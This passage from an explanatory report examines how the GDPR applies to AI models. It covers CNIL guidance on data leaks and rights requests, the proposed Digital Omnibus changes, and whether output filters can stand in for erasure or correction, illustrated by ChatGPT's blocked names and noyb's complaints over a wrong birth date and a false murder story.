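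A leak doesn't prove that the provider was at fault. The CNIL discusses the case of a provider that concluded its model was anonymous before someone extracted personal data from it. The provider may escape liability if its analysis was sufficient and well documented, an unforeseeable technical advance made the extraction possible, and the provider handled the breach properly. The CNIL may still require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model. The CNIL also recommends that providers recheck their analysis regularly and give users a way to report incidents.

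The same reasoning should help a pharmacy that tested its filter, recorded the miss rate and put access control in front of it. It would help much less if the leak were foreseeable. For example, a company that knew its filter missed one name in ten and still gave the model every customer's records would struggle to blame the leak on an advance in technology.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under one of them, companies would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 (LexBlog, 2025). If the pharmacy's filter let through a stranger's name and delivery date, the pharmacy would probably have to report it under the current rule but not under the proposed one. It would probably have to report a leaked antidepressant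 prescription under both.

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. That might have helped companies that replace names with placeholders before sending prompts to a host. The member states rejected the change in the negotiating position they announced on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and similar details with codes.

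Final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. In early October its political camps were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). The privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the privacy rules for its *Ranking*. On 19 November a coalition of civil society groups was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simpler rules (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). In early December 2026 the pharmacy therefore still has 72 hours to report a breach, and the lower threshold for reporting still applies.

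## Whether blocking an output satisfies a request to erase or correct

The GDPR also gives people rights to have data about themselves erased or corrected. When someone asks OpenAI to delete or correct what ChatGPT says about them, the company may respond by blocking the output. Whether that is adequate depends on which right the person is using and what else the company could have done.

### Three rights and four responses

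Three of the rights matter most here. Under the right to rectification, people can have inaccurate data corrected. Under the right to erasure, they can have data deleted in certain cases, such as when a company holds sensitive data about them and no exception allows it. Under the right to object, they can stop a company from using their data on the basis of legitimate interest or a public task, for reasons related to their own situation, unless the company has compelling reasons to continue. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) explains that these rights cover training data, and also the trained model unless it is anonymous. A company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous.

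A company could respond in four ways, which are easy to confuse:

| Response | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the data from the training set | Later models don't learn from it | The current model |
| Removing its influence from the model | The model's parameters | The training set, and older copies of the model |
| Correcting a false statement | The answer to a question about the person | Possibly the answers to differently worded questions |
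| Blocking the statement | What users of one product see | The training set, the model and other products that use it |

The pharmacy can correct or delete its own records, which is better than blocking them. If Ben Morgan moves house, staff can correct his address in the order database, and the assistant will retrieve the new one the next time he asks. If he wants his old chats deleted, the pharmacy can do that easily, so keeping them and filtering them out of answers would be a poor response. Blocking is easier to defend when the data is in the model's parameters.

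### Removing one person from a trained model

Training spreads the effect of one person's data across billions of parameters. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Canadian privacy regulators it isn't currently feasible to make a trained model stop using one person's data. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but the CNIL takes a similar view. It says a company generally can't yet even identify everything a model has memorised about one person unless that person supplies more information.

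Machine unlearning researchers are looking for ways to remove specific data from trained models. One of their tools, influence functions, tracks how much each piece of training data contributes to a model's parameters. The CNIL calls the field promising, but in 2026 retraining a large language model without someone's data was still the only dependable way to remove that data.

The person can help find the information by supplying prompts that bring it up. The developer then has to check where the answer comes from. If the product found the information through a web search, retraining the model wouldn't remove it.

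### When the CNIL accepts a filter

The CNIL treats retraining as the default response if the developer still has the training data. Developers can handle many requests in one retraining, which lowers the cost per request. If retraining costs €20 million (an invented figure), doing it for one person is plainly disproportionate, but doing it for 10,000 people costs €2,000 per person. A developer that was going to train a new model anyway would pay much less.

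Waiting for the next model can take too long, though. If a developer trains a new one every six months and requests arrive evenly, half of the people who make requests will wait more than three months, the longest the GDPR allows. The CNIL suggests using a filter in the meantime, and accepts one as a longer-term answer if retraining would be disproportionate.

Proportionality depends on the possible harm to the person and the cost to the developer. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase their data from a large language model that draws on many public sources. The developer can in principle refuse, because retraining is expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the company must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL also gives false accusations of crime and false reports of death as examples of harm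 that could justify an objection. If unlearning techniques improve, developers may later have to grant requests they can refuse now.

A developer that uses a filter has to show that it is effective and robust, which the CNIL says means that people can't get around it. Few filters would pass that test if regulators applied it literally, since near copies and paraphrases often get through. The CNIL describes filters as imperfect, so it probably expects strong test evidence rather than a guarantee.

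The filter also has to run wherever people use the model. The CNIL expects the developer to ensure this and to give companies that deploy the model a way to apply the filter. If the pharmacy ran a downloaded model, it would have to run the filter too.

### A list of people who asked not to appear

The CNIL prefers general rules to a list of people who have made requests. A general rule might mask every private address in a product that doesn't need to give out addresses. It would protect people who never made a request, including those who don't know that the model has memorised anything about them.

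General rules, such as blocking every name or address, don't suit every product. ChatGPT has to name public figures to answer questions about them, and the pharmacy's assistant has to give customers their own addresses. A company may then need a list of the people whose information it should block. Anyone who stole the list would learn who had asked for privacy and perhaps why, and might also get the details they wanted to hide.

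An outsider can learn some of this without stealing the list, by asking about different people and noting which names the product won't produce. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is on the list and the product always blocks them, but a fault also blocks 1 in 100,000 of everyone else. The chance that a blocked person is on the list is

0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.00001) ≈ 91%

Before the test, the chance was 0.01%. The CNIL therefore asks companies that use a list to keep it secure and to assess whether the filter makes it easier to identify people who objected. A rule that masks everyone's address avoids this problem because it treats people who objected the same as everyone else.

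### The names ChatGPT would not produce

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT couldn't answer the question "Who is David Mayer?". It began a reply, then deleted the text and showed an error message, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it fixed the fault.

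The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still caused errors after the fix, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain and David Faber. OpenAI didn't explain individual cases, but Hood, an Australian mayor, had reason to complain because ChatGPT had named him among those found guilty in a bribery case. According to Fortune (2023), his lawyers said that he had reported the bribes and had never been charged with a crime. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* argues that OpenAI's apparent solution was to make ChatGPT stop whenever it reached his name.

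The errors led people to guess who had asked for privacy. Many suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, an environmentalist and explorer, who said he had never contacted OpenAI, according to ZME Science. Others pointed to a theatre historian named David Mayer, who had once been confused on terrorist watch lists with a Chechen member of ISIS who used the same name. A visible block can therefore draw attention to people whether or not they made a request.

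Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. After one user changed their name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings, it wouldn't acknowledge the name, according to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*. If 200 people share a name, blocking it for one also blocks it for the other 199. One of them might want help with a CV, and another might be a scholar whose work students want to ask about. OpenAI's block on David Mayer was a mistake, but blocking the name at one man's request would have had the same effect on everyone else called David Mayer.

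The pharmacy could avoid this by attaching each restriction to a customer number, so that a request from one Ben Morgan wouldn't stop another from asking about his order. ChatGPT has no such number for people it has learned about from the web. OpenAI says it takes shared names into account when reviewing requests. It has also developed a way to block particular details about a public figure without blocking everything about them.

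### A wrong birth date

The campaign group noyb has brought two complaints that test how far companies must go beyond blocking. It filed the first with the Austrian regulator in April 2024, for an unnamed public figure. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for him. According to the complaint, he asked OpenAI to stop this, but it told him that was impossible and didn't disclose what data the false date came from. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes the company's defence that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research".

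A filter isn't well suited to correcting Schrems's birth date. If it blocks one wrong date, the model can give another. Blocking every birth date for him would stop the errors but also withhold the correct date. OpenAI's newer method of blocking single details might now make such a block possible.

The Austrian regulator tried to settle the case, then decided that it wasn't Austria's alone to handle. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which regulates many large technology companies in the EU, passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* recorded no later step and still listed the case as pending a year and seven months after filing.

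### A murder that never happened

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who isn't a public figure. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were false, but ChatGPT got his home town and the number of his sons right. When he complained, OpenAI sent a standard reply, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025).

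In March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it gave accurate results about the complainant. It also asked the regulator to restrict OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. The Irish commission has since taken over the case. The last entry in noyb's log is from June 2025, and the case was still pending in November 2026.

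Deleting training data probably wouldn't fix an error like this, because a model can invent a story that was never in the data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, raises the prior question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all. The answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen probably appears factual, because ChatGPT gave it in answer to a factual question and mixed it with true details.

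By the time noyb complained, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, and noyb accepted that this might make the story less likely to reappear. OpenAI now also uses search to handle correction requests. When a user asks about the person concerned, OpenAI can prompt the model to search for current information and base its answer on the results. This is closer to correction than a block is, but it depends on accurate sources. For someone as private as Holmen, most of what a search finds may now be news about the false accusation.

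### Whether silence is enough

The argument for accepting a block is that the harm comes from disclosure. People can't read a model's parameters, so the murder story harms Holmen only if it appears in an answer. If a filter reliably stops it, retraining might do little more for him. A block also takes effect sooner than retraining, so fewer people see the story.

Blocking an output leaves the data in the model, and anyone who has a copy of the model can run it without the filter. The data could also affect an answer without appearing in it. Suppose an employer asks an assistant to rank job applicants, and the model has learned to associate one of them with a crime. The assistant could rank that applicant last without mentioning the crime, so the filter would have nothing to block.

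The GDPR separately requires a company to take every reasonable step to ensure that inaccurate data is "erased or rectified without delay", and noyb bases the Holmen complaint on this accuracy duty. Someone who asks for a correction usually wants people to get the right answer. Blocking Hood's name hides the false claim that he was guilty of bribery, but it also hides his role in reporting the bribes.

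The words "every reasonable step" leave some room for a block when nothing better is feasible. In the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (2026), Canada's regulators accept under their own laws that blocking might be "the only viable alternative to correction" for some errors. When OpenAI can't correct an error, it puts the person's verified details on a list, and filters check users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers against it. For deletion requests, OpenAI also filters the details out of future training runs.

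The regulators still found that OpenAI had failed to give people an adequate way to correct or delete their data. OpenAI acts only if it can verify that the information relates to the person asking, and it gave no figures for how often it can do so. This is hardest to verify for people with common names. A man named David Mayer might therefore be unable to get his own details blocked, yet still be harmed by a block meant for someone else with his name.

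The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved after OpenAI added safeguards, including a tool that masks personal details in training data. OpenAI still keeps the original unmasked data, so masking does not fully delete those details. The regulators in Alberta and British Columbia left the complaint unresolved because OpenAI had no consent to use data scraped from the web, and an output filter can't fix that lack of consent.

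Blocking therefore seems a reasonable answer for a private person who mainly wants ChatGPT to stop mentioning them, if retraining would be disproportionate and the filter works well. It is a weaker answer for someone like Hood, who has an interest in people learning the truth. In either case, the company should tell the person what it has done. The CNIL recommends that a company explain whether its response to a request covers the training data or the model, especially when deleting data from the training set leaves the current model unchanged.
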